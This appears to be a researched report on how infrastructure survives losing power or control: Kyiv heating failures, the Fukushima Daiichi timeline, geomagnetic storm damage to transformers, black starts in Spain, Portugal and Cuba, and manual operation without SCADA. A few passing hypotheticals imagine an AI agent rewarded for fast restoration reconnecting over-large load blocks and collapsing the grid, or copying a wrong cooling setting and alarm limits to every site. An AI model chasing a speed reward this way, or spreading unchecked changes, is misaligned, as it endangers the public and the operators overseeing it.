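Kyiv had the largest recent failure of this kind in the winter of 2025–26, after Russian attacks on its heat and power plants. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that outages lasting several days repeatedly left about 6,000 of the city's 11,000 blocks of flats without heat, affecting an estimated two million people. When the plants could supply only limited heat, many flats cooled to as little as 12 °C. Outdoor temperatures fell to about −20 °C.

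Workers had to drain radiators and pipes because water expands as it freezes and can split them. Draining protects a building but slows recovery, because crews then have to refill each system and remove the air. In Kyiv, old pipes often burst when hot water returned, flooding whole stacks of flats served by the same vertical pipe. As with relighting gas, the recovery time then depends more on the number of buildings than on the original fault.

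Operators therefore have to predict how long the heat will be off, because draining the pipes too early creates days of unnecessary work, while the pipes may split if they wait too long. The cooling formula helps them estimate how long they can wait. With the temperatures used above, a building takes about three times as long to reach freezing point as to reach 12 °C, whatever its time constant. A block that cooled to 12 °C in half a day would have roughly another day before its rooms reached freezing point, though its coldest pipes would have less. The flats in Kyiv can't be used to test this estimate because many still had some heat.

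Kyiv's experience shows more about what happens to buildings without heat than about how heating systems cope with power cuts, because the attacks had wrecked the plants themselves. The city's layout also affected how far the failure spread. Stubbe and colleagues found that the right bank of the Dnipro, which had many small boiler houses and some protected generators, coped better than the left bank, which depended on large plants. The district of Troieshchyna, home to 260,000 people, relied on one high-voltage substation and one heat and power plant. In Zaporizhzhia, 12.5 MW of small generators let the city's large boiler plants run without the grid during the coldest periods.

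### Heat in a reactor after shutdown

A nuclear reactor has the opposite problem to a furnace, because it keeps producing heat after it has shut down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission go on decaying. A common approximation for this decay heat is

P(t) = 0.062 × P0 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + t_run)^(−0.2)]

where P0 is the reactor's heat output at full power, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and t_run is how long it ran before that. After a year of operation, decay heat is about 1% of full power an hour after shutdown, 0.4% after a day and 0.2% after a week.

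A reactor that produces 1,400 MW of heat, about the size of Unit 1 at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, still gives off 14 MW one hour after shutdown, enough to boil away 22 tonnes of water an hour at atmospheric pressure. If nobody replaces the water, its level falls below the top of the fuel, which overheats and eventually melts. The hot metal around the fuel also reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode.

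If a nuclear plant loses grid power, diesel generators start automatically to power its cooling, as most did in Spain in 2025. Losing both the grid and the diesels is called a station blackout. Batteries can then run instruments and valves, and some cooling systems use the reactor's own steam to drive a pump. *Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, states that plants generally have equipment to survive a station blackout for 4 to 72 hours. The units at Fukushima Daiichi were designed for eight hours, the capacity of their batteries.

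### Fukushima Daiichi, hour by hour

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's connections to the grid. The three running reactors shut down, and the diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. Of the 13 diesel generators, only one, at Unit 6, could still supply power.

| Time after the station blackout | What happened |
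|---|---|
| 0 (15:37 on 11 March) | Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current |
| Within about 15 minutes | Units 1, 2 and 4 lost battery power too |
| About 3 hours | Fuel damage began in Unit 1, according to later calculations |
| About 6 hours | The first mobile power supply arrived |
| 12.5 hours | A fire engine began to pump fresh water into Unit 1 |
| 20 hours | Unit 3's steam-driven cooling pump stopped, and an emergency system took over an hour later |
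| 24 hours | A hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 wrecked a newly connected power supply |
| 35 hours | Unit 3 lost its remaining cooling |
| About 69 hours | Unit 2's cooling failed |
| 9 days | Units 1 and 2 had outside power again |
| More than 14 days | Units 3 and 4 had outside power again |

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor condensed in pipes submerged in tanks of cold water and flowed back by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours of cooling. But the IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events* shows that operators had closed a valve and stopped the condenser at 15:34, three minutes before the blackout, because their procedures limited how fast the reactor could cool. Without working instruments, they did not learn until 18:18 that the valves were shut. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear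 Accident* (2014) cites an analysis by TEPCO, the plant's owner, that puts the start of core damage at about 18:50.

The operators were unlucky in their timing, but leaving the condenser on might not have saved the reactor. The condenser's valves were designed to close if their control circuit lost battery power, since the circuit could then no longer detect a broken pipe. This was a safe response to a leak but dangerous in a blackout, because the inner valves could not reopen without alternating current. According to the IAEA, the valves' final position depended on the order in which the power supplies failed.

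Unit 3's batteries still worked, and its operators switched off less important equipment to make them last. The National Research Council says the batteries had enough capacity to run the cooling systems for up to 36 hours, but the first pump stopped after 20 hours. The Government of Japan suspected that the batteries controlling the valves might have run down, but did not know the cause.

Cooling at Unit 3 ended when operators deliberately stopped the emergency pump. It was running at low steam pressure, and they feared that its turbine would break and release radioactive steam. They intended to use a diesel fire pump instead, but that pump worked only at low reactor pressure, and the relief valves needed to keep the pressure down would not open. The operators tried for about 45 minutes to restart the emergency pump, without success. Workers later opened the relief valves with batteries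 taken from cars. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it treated a stop command as reversible. Confirming that the replacement works before stopping the original would be safer, though the operators at Unit 3 also had reason to fear waiting.

Unit 2's steam-driven pump was designed to run for at least four hours. Operators restarted it just before they lost power, and simulations cited by the National Research Council indicate that it kept the core cool for nearly 70 hours without control or battery power. The extra time did not save the reactor, partly because the explosion at Unit 3 damaged the arrangements for releasing pressure from Unit 2.

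Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station (NPS) Accident* (2013) estimates that Unit 1 went without water for about 14 hours, and Units 2 and 3 for about 6.5 hours. All three reactors melted down. Unit 5 avoided a meltdown because it had been shut down before the earthquake and so produced much less heat, and because workers connected it to Unit 6's surviving generator after about 16.5 hours.

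The used-fuel pools also lost their cooling, but they hold a lot of water and heat up slowly. On 16 March, five days after the earthquake, a helicopter crew saw that water still covered the fuel in Unit 4's pool, which had the highest heat load on the site.

A grid failure alone would probably not have caused the Fukushima meltdowns. The diesel generators had started, but the tsunami then disabled them, along with their switchgear and many of the batteries. A mistaken command on the grid can cut off a plant's outside supply but should leave its generators intact. The greater concern is a blackout that outlasts the generators' fuel. American guidance calls for about seven days' supply on site. After that, the plant depends on deliveries, which are harder to arrange when a whole region has no power.

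After the accident, other countries ran "stress tests" to reassess their plants against extreme natural hazards. They also installed more backup power and water supplies and improved protection against floods and earthquakes, according to the IAEA. American operators now keep portable pumps and generators at their plants, with more in two regional depots. Portable equipment can be stored away from the hazard, but it must arrive in time. At Fukushima Daiichi, 23 power supply vehicles had arrived by 10:15 the next morning, and workers needed another five hours to connect power to Unit 1.

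### Survival times compared

Each measured time below comes from a single event, so damage can occur after that long but may not always. Design values are the times engineers planned for. At Fukushima Daiichi, the actual times were much shorter in some cases and much longer in others.

| Time without power or cooling | System | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | Yokkaichi chip plant, 2010 | More than two days to recover | Measured |
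| 13 minutes | Yokkaichi chip plant, 2019 | About six weeks to recover | Measured |
| About 3 hours | Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, with no cooling | Fuel damage began | Calculated afterwards |
| At least 4 hours | Unit 2's steam-driven pump | Cooling without alternating current | Design value; it ran for nearly 70 hours |
| 5.5 hours | Portland aluminium smelter | More than 200 pots froze; about ten months to recover | Measured |
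| 8 hours | Fukushima Daiichi's batteries | End of planned blackout endurance | Design value; some failed within 15 minutes |
| About 12 hours | Mykolaiv water pumps with solar panels and a battery | No interruption | Measured |
| 10 to 20 hours | Town water tanks, with and without burst pipes | Tanks run dry | Hypothetical example |
| 35 to 69 hours | Unheated flats at −20 °C outside | Rooms reach freezing point | Calculated from assumed time constants |
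| 4 to 72 hours | Nuclear plants in general | End of planned blackout endurance | Design value |
| 5 days | Unit 4's fuel pool, without cooling | Water still covered the fuel | Measured |
| About 7 days | Diesel fuel at American nuclear plants | Deliveries needed | Design value |
| 9 to 14 days | Fukushima Daiichi Units 1 to 4 | Outside power returned, long after three meltdowns | Measured |

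## What geomagnetic storms show about losing many transformers at once

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by a cloud of charged particles from the sun. It can push unwanted current through hundreds of large transformers at once, which makes it the best natural test of whether one cause can destroy many of them. Storms have blacked out Quebec and damaged a handful of transformers, but nobody has seen a storm destroy many at once. Forecasts of such a loss come from models.

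### How a solar storm heats a transformer

The particles take between 14 and 96 hours to reach Earth, according to NERC's *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* (2012). They disturb electric currents of millions of amperes high in the atmosphere. This makes the magnetic field at ground level fluctuate, which creates an electric field in the ground, measured in volts per kilometre. Large transformers usually have an earth connection called the neutral. The electric field drives current out of the ground through one transformer's neutral, along the power line and back into the ground through another. This geomagnetically induced current varies so slowly that it acts on a transformer almost like direct current.

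For a single line, the current is roughly

I = E × L / (r × L + R)

where E is the electric field, L is the length of the line, r is the line's resistance per kilometre and R is the resistance of the transformers and earth connections at its ends. Take a hypothetical line with E = 2 volts per kilometre, r = 0.01 ohms per kilometre and R = 1 ohm. If it is 100 km long, it carries 100 amperes, and if it is 1,000 km long, 182. A longer line collects more voltage but also has more resistance, so the current can never exceed E/r, or 200 amperes here. This current divides among the line's three conductors, or phases, so 100 amperes in the neutral is about 33 amperes per phase.

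A transformer's iron core is designed to carry a magnetic flux that swings equally far in both directions. Direct current adds a constant flux, so for half of each cycle the total exceeds what the core can carry. This half-cycle saturation makes the transformer draw a short, sharp pulse of extra current in every cycle. NERC describes a simulation in which 20 amperes of direct current per phase raised the magnetising current of a 100 MVA transformer from 2.2 to 88 amperes.

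The excess flux heats the tank and steel supports, creating hot spots that can damage nearby insulation. The pulses contain harmonics, currents at multiples of the grid's frequency, which can cause relays to trip healthy equipment. A saturated transformer also absorbs far more reactive power, which lowers the voltage around it.

Hot spots take minutes to form, while a grid can collapse much faster. Under a steady direct current, the temperature approaches its final value exponentially. For a steel plate inside one 750 MVA transformer, the time constant was about five minutes, so a two-minute peak would produce only a third of the final rise and a five-minute peak 63%. According to NERC (2017), the strongest local peaks last two to five minutes, so a transformer may never reach the temperature that the peak current would eventually cause.

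### The Quebec blackout of March 1989

Quebec's grid was unusually exposed. Its 735,000-volt lines carried hydroelectric power about 1,000 km south across rock that conducts electricity poorly, so the storm's current flowed through the lines instead. The grid also depended on static compensators, which steady the voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power.

At about 2:44 a.m. on 13 March 1989, harmonics from saturated transformers caused relays to trip seven compensators within 59 seconds. The voltage collapsed 25 seconds later. According to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, voltage and power swung more and more widely until the lines from James Bay, in the north, disconnected and the whole grid went down within seconds. About six million people lost power.

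The compensators had only minor damage, so this was a common-cause failure in which the relays switched off equipment that could mostly have kept working. Recovery was therefore quick. According to the National Academies, 48% of the power was back after five hours and 83% after nine.

Overvoltage damaged two step-up transformers at the La Grande 4 power station, a shunt reactor, and a transformer belonging to one of the compensators. NERC attributes this damage to the sudden loss of load and the break-up of the grid, rather than directly to the storm's current. Long lines that suddenly carry little power produce a surplus of reactive power, as Spain's did in 2025. A similar collapse with another cause could therefore have damaged the same transformers.

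### Salem, South Africa and the doubts about cause

The clearest case of a storm's current damaging a large transformer occurred the same night at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Unit 1's step-up transformer became noisy and absorbed an extra 50 megavolt-amperes of reactive power. Its oil contained unacceptable levels of combustible gas, a sign of overheating. The plant took it out of service a week later, and inspectors found burnt connections between the low-voltage windings in two of its three single-phase units.

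The windings had an old design in which stray flux could drive a large current round the loop formed by two parallel sections. Salem's Unit 2 transformers had the same design, and another storm that September may have slightly damaged one of them. The physical explanation is convincing, but it also suggests the design was unusually vulnerable. In Virginia, the March storm heated parts of another transformer's tank to an estimated 400 °C and discoloured the paint, but inspectors found no damage inside.

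The South African evidence is weaker. After the storms of late 2003, gas levels rose in several transformers owned by the utility Eskom. Two tripped in November, and four more tripped or had to come out of service over the following year. The timing suggests a connection, and inspectors found heat damage in the paper insulation. But the damage was small and local, and the gases indicated fairly low temperatures. NERC also mentions corrosive oil as a possible contributor, because it can form copper sulphide where a transformer heats up and weaken the insulation. The storms may have started the damage or only sped up the failure of transformers that were already in poor condition.

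During the same storms, a transformer in southern Sweden carried a heavier current, an estimated 330 amperes, with no reported harm to it. However, a relay that was too sensitive to harmonics tripped a line, causing a blackout of 20 to 50 minutes.

### The dispute over mass transformer loss

The best-known warning comes from John Kappenman, a consultant at the American firm Metatech, who estimated that a severe storm could put more than 300 large American transformers at risk. A National Academies workshop publicised his estimate in 2008. Its report also gave a possible cost of $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year and a recovery time of four to ten years.

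Kappenman (2010), in *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid*, simulated a storm expected about once in 30 years, in which the magnetic field changes by 2,400 nanoteslas a minute. In the simulation, about 216 transformers received more cumulative current than Salem's had in 1989. The United States has roughly 2,000 transformers at the highest voltages, according to *GIC–Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025), so 216 would be about one in nine.

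In 2012, by contrast, NERC found that a severe storm was far more likely to cause a voltage collapse, as in Quebec, than to destroy many transformers. NERC expected a collapse to last hours or days, whereas replacing transformers without a nearby spare would take months. In comments to the federal regulator, NERC (2012) still allowed for the loss of "a limited number of vulnerable transformers".

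| Assumption | Kappenman | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the storm | 2,400 nanoteslas a minute, or 4,800 in a severe storm centred on 50 degrees latitude | 5 volts per kilometre, or 20 where the ground conducts poorly |
| Measure of danger | Current above 30 or 90 amperes per phase, or more exposure than Salem's | Steel parts hotter than 200 °C |
| Treatment of design | Counts exposed transformers across the country | Calculates the heating of two particular transformers |

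The choice between counting by current and counting by temperature matters most. In NERC's 5-volt case, a steel plate warmed by 8 °C in one of two transformers and by 48 °C in the other. In the 20-volt case, the first stayed at or below 130 °C, while the second was above 200 °C for 14 minutes. Two transformers in the same storm can therefore have very different chances of survival, and a count based on current alone cannot distinguish them.

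Full-scale tests support NERC's view of sound modern transformers. Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, fed 75 amperes of direct current into large transformers for an hour, and the hottest steel part was 52 °C hotter than the oil. Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator, raised the neutral current in two transformers to 200 amperes in steps of 10 to 15 minutes, without damaging them. But these tests covered only a few transformers, and a national fleet includes old ones with damp insulation and winding designs like Salem's.

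NERC's 20-volt case is also consistent with Kappenman's concern, although its current was more than ten times what Quebec and Salem's owner experienced in 1989. The 200 °C limit represents an acceptable level of risk, and nobody knows exactly how much hotter a transformer has to get before it fails.

Despite their disagreement, Kappenman and NERC both see a risk of grid collapse, which Kappenman's simulations show across large regions. A collapse would probably protect many transformers, because the storm's direct current does little to heat them once the alternating voltage is gone. Transformers may suffer the most damage if the grid keeps running through hours of strong direct current.

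Kappenman's figure of 216 is best treated as a count of exposed transformers. A storm would probably destroy only a small fraction of them, but that could still be more than the number of suitable spares. A more reassuring study by PNNL, an American national laboratory, found that the western grid was not substantially at risk. It considered only lines that were longer than 150 miles (about 240 km) and had no series capacitors, which block direct current. Excluding shorter lines is doubtful, because in the example above a 100 km line carries about 70% as much current as a 150-mile one.

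### The storms of 2024 and 2025

The storm of May 2024 was a fairly strong test. It produced the highest peak currents in NERC's database, which goes back to 2013, according to Olson (2026) in *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid*. Neutral currents exceeded 90 amperes in five of NERC's six regions, though only at some transformers. This is about 30 amperes per phase, the lower of Kappenman's thresholds.

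The North American grid supplied all its customers throughout the three days. Owners reported five equipment events: voltage-support equipment went out of service twice and overvoltage protection equipment once, one generator disconnected, and operators reduced the output of another. NERC also mentions unexpected line trips and high-temperature alarms on transformers. These are the same early steps as in Quebec, but this time the grid had enough reactive power to withstand them.

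Forecasts had given American operators time to prepare. Preparation also helped in New Zealand, where the grid operator, Transpower, disconnected selected lines under a plan it had adopted in 2023, and no customer lost power. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 "Gannon" G5* (2025) gives a peak current of about 113 amperes after the disconnections, compared with a modelled 200 amperes without them.

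Another storm in November 2025 produced some of the highest currents in the American Midwest. By April 2026, owners had reported no equipment outages from the 2025 storms, although NERC was still collecting data on the currents.

These results make it less likely that currents of about 30 amperes per phase would destroy many transformers. They are weaker evidence about storms several times stronger, or about slow damage of the kind suspected in South Africa.

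### The American design standard

Since 2016, the US energy regulator has required planning for the high end of a once-in-a-century storm. The current version of the standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, sets the peak electric field at

E(peak) = 8 × α × β volts per kilometre

where α adjusts for magnetic latitude and β for how well the ground conducts. Both equal 1 in Quebec-type rock at 60 degrees. At 50 degrees, α is 0.3. With the β of 0.81 that the standard gives for New England, the planning field falls to about 1.9 volts per kilometre. Planners must also study a local peak of 12 volts per kilometre, with similar adjustments.

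Owners have to study the heating of any transformer that would carry at least 75 amperes per phase in the main scenario, or 85 in the local one. If the voltage would fail the standard's tests, planners have to correct the problem, usually within two years for changes in operation and four for new hardware. They may plan to disconnect customers to keep the grid stable.

The latitude adjustment is much of the remaining disagreement. Kappenman's severe storm is at full strength at 50 degrees, where the standard assumes less than a third of it. The standard's main scenario also averages the field over a wide area, though NERC supplements this with the stronger local peak. The Secure the Grid Coalition (2025), an American advocacy group, warns that the next extreme solar storm could collapse an unprotected national grid. The coalition also promotes a particular device for blocking the current,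 and says that about $4 billion would protect the whole country (Secure the Grid Coalition, 2026). FERC (2026) rejected the coalition's complaint against the standard.

### What carries over to other common causes

The number of transformers lost to a single cause depends on how many it reaches and what fraction of those fail. If it reaches 200, a 2% failure rate means four losses and a 50% rate means 100. Storms show that the fraction can be small even when many transformers are exposed, because transformers differ in design and condition. Kappenman notes that the variety of transformers in the north-eastern United States makes shared spares largely unworkable. That variety also makes it less likely that one cause will break them all. A utility that standardised its transformers could swap them more easily, but they would also share any weakness.

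Damage like that in Quebec could also happen without a solar storm. If an engineer or an AI agent entered a wrong setting, many voltage-control devices could trip at once, and the resulting overvoltage could damage transformers at several sites. Quebec's experience suggests that most customers could still get power back the same day.

But p could be much higher for other causes. A storm usually gives hours of warning, its peaks last minutes and its strength varies from place to place. It also leaves the transformers' pumps, fans and temperature alarms working. A wrong cooling setting that an agent copied to every site could affect all of them for days, especially if the same mistake raised the alarm limits. Storms also do not expose transformers to the sudden magnetic forces of an out-of-phase closing, which can wreck the windings before they overheat.

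## Restarting a dead grid

Operators have to restart a dead grid in pieces, even if all its equipment is intact. They begin with power from a live neighbouring grid or from the few generators that can start without an outside supply.

### Why most power stations cannot start alone

A coal-fired power station uses perhaps 5 to 8% of its output to run its own equipment. Pumps force water into the boiler, fans blow in air, mills grind the coal and other pumps keep oil flowing through the bearings. A 500 MW unit might therefore need around 30 MW before it can deliver anything, far more than a typical emergency generator supplies. A nuclear plant needs outside power for cooling, so reconnecting it is urgent at the start of a restoration.

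Most wind and solar plants cannot lead a restart, even in good weather. Their inverters, which convert the plant's output into alternating current, need to copy a voltage wave already on the grid, and a dead grid has none. *Retrospective and Lessons from a blackout* (2025), a paper from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, puts the share of such generation in Spain at about 80%. It recommends adding "grid-forming" inverters, which create their own voltage wave and can work with batteries.

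### From the first generator to the next plant

The first unit in a black start is often hydroelectric, because it needs only enough power to open its water gates and magnetise its rotor. A battery or a small diesel generator can supply that. Some gas turbines can also start this way. The starting equipment may hold enough energy for only a few attempts.

Operators then connect the unit to a line leading to a larger power station. An almost unloaded line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, as it did in Spain before the 2025 collapse. The amount is

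Q = 2π × f × C × V² × L

where f is the frequency, C is the line's capacitance per kilometre, V is its voltage and L is its length. With a typical capacitance of 12 nanofarads per kilometre, a 100 km line at 400,000 volts produces about 60 megavolt-amperes of reactive power. A 100 MVA generator might be able to absorb only 30 or 40, so the voltage would climb until a relay tripped the line or the insulation failed. The same line at 220,000 volts would produce about 18. Operators can therefore choose a lower-voltage route, connect a shunt reactor first or run the generator below its normal voltage.

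Energising the transformers along the route can also disrupt a restart. When a breaker connects a transformer at an unlucky point in the voltage wave, the magnetic flux in its core can briefly reach twice its normal peak, or more if the core was still magnetised from before. The core then saturates, as in a solar storm, and the transformer draws pulses of current that are often several times its rated current and take seconds to die away. This inrush has little effect on a strong grid, but on a small island it can distort the voltage and trip the only generator. One remedy is to connect the generator, line and transformer while they are all dead and then raise the voltage slowly.

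Once power reaches the second station, its staff can start the pumps and fans, one large motor at a time. Heating the boiler and turbine evenly then takes hours. The station also needs customers to supply soon after it connects, because most steam units cannot run steadily at very low output.

### How a large block of customers stops an island

When operators connect a block of customers, the extra energy comes at first from the spinning mass of the generators, which slow down. The frequency starts to fall at the rate

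df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the size of the block and S is the generators' total rating. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the spinning mass could supply the full rated output by itself. Meanwhile the governor opens the turbine's valves. If it raises the output at a steady rate r, the frequency stops falling when output has caught up with demand, and the total drop is

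Δf = f₀ × ΔP² / (4 × H × S × r)

The frequency drop grows with the square of the block of load being reconnected, so doubling the block makes the drop four times as deep. An island with one 100 MVA generator, an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds and a governor that adds 5 MW a second can be compared with an island five times as large, where the governors together add 25 MW a second.

| Block of customers | Drop in the 100 MVA island | Drop in the 500 MVA island |
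|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 0.16 Hz | 0.01 Hz |
| 10 MW | 0.63 Hz | 0.03 Hz |
| 30 MW | 5.6 Hz, if the generator stayed connected | 0.23 Hz |

The small generator could carry 30 MW comfortably if it had time to adjust. But the frequency would fall below 47.5 Hz after about a second and a half, when the governor had added less than 8 MW. European generators should stay connected for at least 30 minutes down to 47.5 Hz, according to INESC TEC, but below that their relays may trip them, which would black out the island again. Real hydroelectric units can do slightly worse, because opening the gate briefly lowers the water pressure at the turbine.

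In 2025, Portuguese operators began by reconnecting blocks of about 5 MW, then increased the size to 10 and later 30 MW as their islands grew. INESC TEC notes that reconnecting too quickly can cause new collapses, and that some occurred. An AI agent rewarded for restoring customers quickly might choose larger blocks and cause a collapse that undoes hours of work. It would have few past restarts to learn from, since blackouts on this scale are rare.

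Customers who have been without power for hours also draw more than usual when they are reconnected. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally run at different times, but after a long outage they all start together. Suppose a block usually draws 5 MW, of which 3 MW comes from appliances that run a third of the time. It would draw 11 MW at first, and the frequency drop in the small island would be 0.76 Hz instead of 0.16 Hz. The extra demand can last from half an hour to several hours.

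Rooftop solar panels make a block's demand harder to predict. They usually stay disconnected for some minutes after the voltage returns, so the grid first supplies the block's full demand and then much less. On a small island, that drop can push the frequency too high just after the operators have steadied it.

### Joining islands

Two islands run at slightly different frequencies, so operators have to synchronize them before connecting them, because connecting them out of phase can cause damage. One power station then leads frequency control for both, because two stations correcting the same error can work against each other.

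A merged island is much steadier. In the simplified formula, joining two identical islands cuts the frequency drop from any block of load to a quarter, because the spinning mass and the governors' response both double. But a fault in one half can bring down the other, so operators usually wait until both islands are stable before joining them.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 and 29 April 2025

Spain's restart relied first on its neighbours and then on its own black-start plants, whereas Portugal had to begin alone, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The times below are in Spanish time and come from ENTSO-E (2025) and the Spanish government's investigation, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*.

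| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapsed |
| 12:44 | France energised a 400,000-volt line into the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Morocco energised its link to southern Spain |
| 13:07 | The first 31 MW of Spanish customers reconnected, at Irún near the French border |
| 13:35 | France energised a second route, into Catalonia |
| 14:34 | The Moroccan link tripped, and the southern island had to start again |
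| 14:46 | All Spain's nuclear plants had outside power for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | The first Spanish thermal unit connected |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants started, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | Spain energised a 220,000-volt line into Portugal |
| 19:32 to 19:53 | The main Spanish islands joined |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid was complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid was complete |
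| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand was back |

Help from abroad came within minutes because the French and Moroccan grids were still running. France could use 400,000-volt lines from the start, probably because its large grid could easily absorb their reactive power. Morocco supplied about 100 MW at first. Spanish operators used these connections to build three main islands in Catalonia, the Basque Country and the south, and tried to start others from hydroelectric plants.

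The local restarts went less well. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 15:30. Power Magazine reports that attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to energise these areas from neighbouring ones. La Moncloa found that several plants required to start unaided could not run stably after starting, and joined the grid only when voltage reached them from elsewhere. This delayed the basic network of lines and power stations that the rest of the restoration needed.

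Portugal's recovery shows how much a live neighbouring grid helps. The country's first black-start plant took more than three and a half hours to start successfully. Once the line from Spain provided a stable frequency to follow, Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid in less than six hours.

Even with the lines live, Spain could reconnect customers only as fast as power stations became available. It had 13 thermal units connected at 21:20, 21 at 23:32 and 31 at 03:09. La Moncloa gives both 22:30 and 23:32 as the time when about half of demand was back. Restoring the first half therefore took ten or eleven hours, and restoring nearly all the rest took about eight more.

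Communication failures slowed the last stage. Several distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely, even after the voltage had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers. They had to send crews, who had trouble reaching their control centres by phone. Power Magazine reports that the transmission operators' voice systems kept working while those of distributors and generators failed. Thinly populated areas took longer because they had more substations to restore for the same demand.

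Solar plants were a problem during the restart as well as before the collapse. Operators could not control some renewable plants and had little data on the output of small ones, which made the islands harder to keep stable. Spain kept its limit on output from renewable, cogeneration and waste plants until 07:03 the next morning.

ENTSO-E's investigators recommend compulsory tests of black start and island operation every three years. Digital Substation adds that plants should repeat the tests after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection. The island test is essential because a plant can start perfectly and still fail when the first customers connect, as several Spanish plants apparently did. The investigators also want grid companies and power stations to practise together at least every three years, and they want clear rules for reconnecting small solar plants during a restart.

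Grid operators and important generators should also have voice and data links that can run for at least 24 hours without public networks. That would have covered the 16 hours Spain's transmission grid needed to restart, but not a two-day restart. The recommendations are voluntary, so their effect depends largely on whether national regulators adopt them.

### What makes a restart take days

A long restart drains the batteries it depends on. Substation batteries often last about eight hours, and those at mobile phone masts may last less. Once a substation's batteries are empty, crews have to bring in a generator before they can safely energise the substation. Spain had 680 transmission substations. If each needed four hours from one of 50 crews, the visits alone would take about 54 hours. Spanish distributors could not operate some substations remotely. Drained batteries could explain some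 of these cases, but so could failed telecommunications.

Broken equipment matters most when operators have no way around it. At 21:39, a faulty breaker stopped Spanish operators from connecting one of the lines to Portugal, and the fault took five hours to fix. This hardly mattered because they had connected the parallel line two minutes earlier. If the only route from a black-start unit to the next power station runs through a wrecked transformer, the unit may be useless until someone repairs the transformer or finds another route.

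If the Texas grid had collapsed in February 2021, its links to neighbouring grids might not have helped restart it, because they all use direct current and many older direct-current links need a live grid at both ends. Cold and fuel problems also disabled some of its black-start units at times during the storm, though it is unclear how many could have started in the early hours of 15 February.

Having many black-start units does not guarantee a restart if the cause of the blackout also disables them. If ten units each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least half is about 0.2%. But a cold spell can freeze the same kind of pipe at every unit or cut off the gas they share. Gas wells and compressors may also need electricity, so a blackout can cut off the fuel needed to restart the grid. Storing fuel on site and protecting units against cold would therefore probably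 help Texas more than adding units of the same kind.

Cuba's grid is not connected to any other country's, and by 18 September 2026 it had collapsed completely eight times that year, including six times after the start of July. On 7 July, the morning after one of those collapses, the country was still largely without power (Vasquez, 2026, *Cuba Faces Prolonged Blackout Nearly 24 Hours After National Grid Collapse*). The state utility, Unión Eléctrica, had found no malfunction in the thermal units that were running (Jimenez, 2026, *Massive Blackout*), but Cuba's largest power station had broken down three days earlier (14ymedio, 2026, *Colapsa de nuevo el sistema eléctrico nacional en Cuba*).

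Cuba's utility restarted the grid from small local generators, serving essential customers first, and then joined the pieces. The grid collapsed again on 10 July. When the utility had reconnected it on 12 July, only three large thermal units were reported running (Torres, 2026, *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout*). Another national blackout followed within days. In early August the grid collapsed twice in less than 48 hours (Castillo, 2026, *The Cuban Electric Company Announces Restoration of National Power Grid*). On 18 September, two 220,000-volt lines from Matanzas failed one after the other, and the whole country lost power within minutes (Mendoza, 2026, *Power Restoration Efforts Progress After Cuba's Electrical System Collapse*).

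A shortage of fuel and working power stations probably explains much of this pattern of repeated collapse. A grid that restarts with few generators has little spinning mass and little spare output, so losing one more line or generator can shut it down again. After each collapse, operators have to start again from the small islands, perhaps with less fuel than before.

The utility declared the grid reconnected on 19 September, but reconnecting the transmission system does not restore electricity to homes (Marquez, 2026, *Electrical Grid Restored Across Cuba, Claims UNE*). After the July collapses, people in many places complained online that they still had no power (Diario de Cuba, 2026, *La Unión Eléctrica da por restablecido el sistema y los cubanos rebaten*). These complaints don't measure how many homes were dark, but a grid with too little generation has to keep rationing electricity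 after the restart is complete.

Cuba had old plants, little fuel and no neighbouring grid to import power from, yet it usually reconnected its grid within about two days. A single restart is therefore unlikely to take weeks if the equipment is mostly intact. Customers could still go without reliable power for weeks if the grid keeps collapsing or fuel does not arrive.

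## Running infrastructure by hand after control systems fail

Operators can lose remote control of a network while its breakers, valves and pumps all still work. If staff can operate this equipment on site, service may return within hours, even if the control system takes months to repair. But manual operation needs many more people, and a large network has far more sites than crews.

### What manual operation requires

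Equipment needs local controls to be run by hand. A substation breaker usually has a switch on its own cabinet, and a battery or charged spring supplies the force to move the breaker, so a crew can close it without a signal from the control room.

FERC (2017) asked eight American utilities how they would restart a dead grid without SCADA, their remote control system. All eight said they could do it, though more slowly. Their black-start generators can start without SCADA, and power station staff can read the frequency on their own instruments and report it by phone. An operator tells a crew at the substation which breaker to close, and the crew closes it and reads back the voltage. Control room staff mark each live line on a paper diagram, sometimes with coloured pins, and use a spreadsheet to track the spare generation in each island.

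Manual operation therefore depends on voice communication. The utilities expected mobile networks to be overloaded in a large blackout, and some doubted that satellite phones would have enough capacity. Many had their own radio systems. Crews also need up-to-date paper instructions, which some utilities keep at the substations and one keeps in its vehicles.

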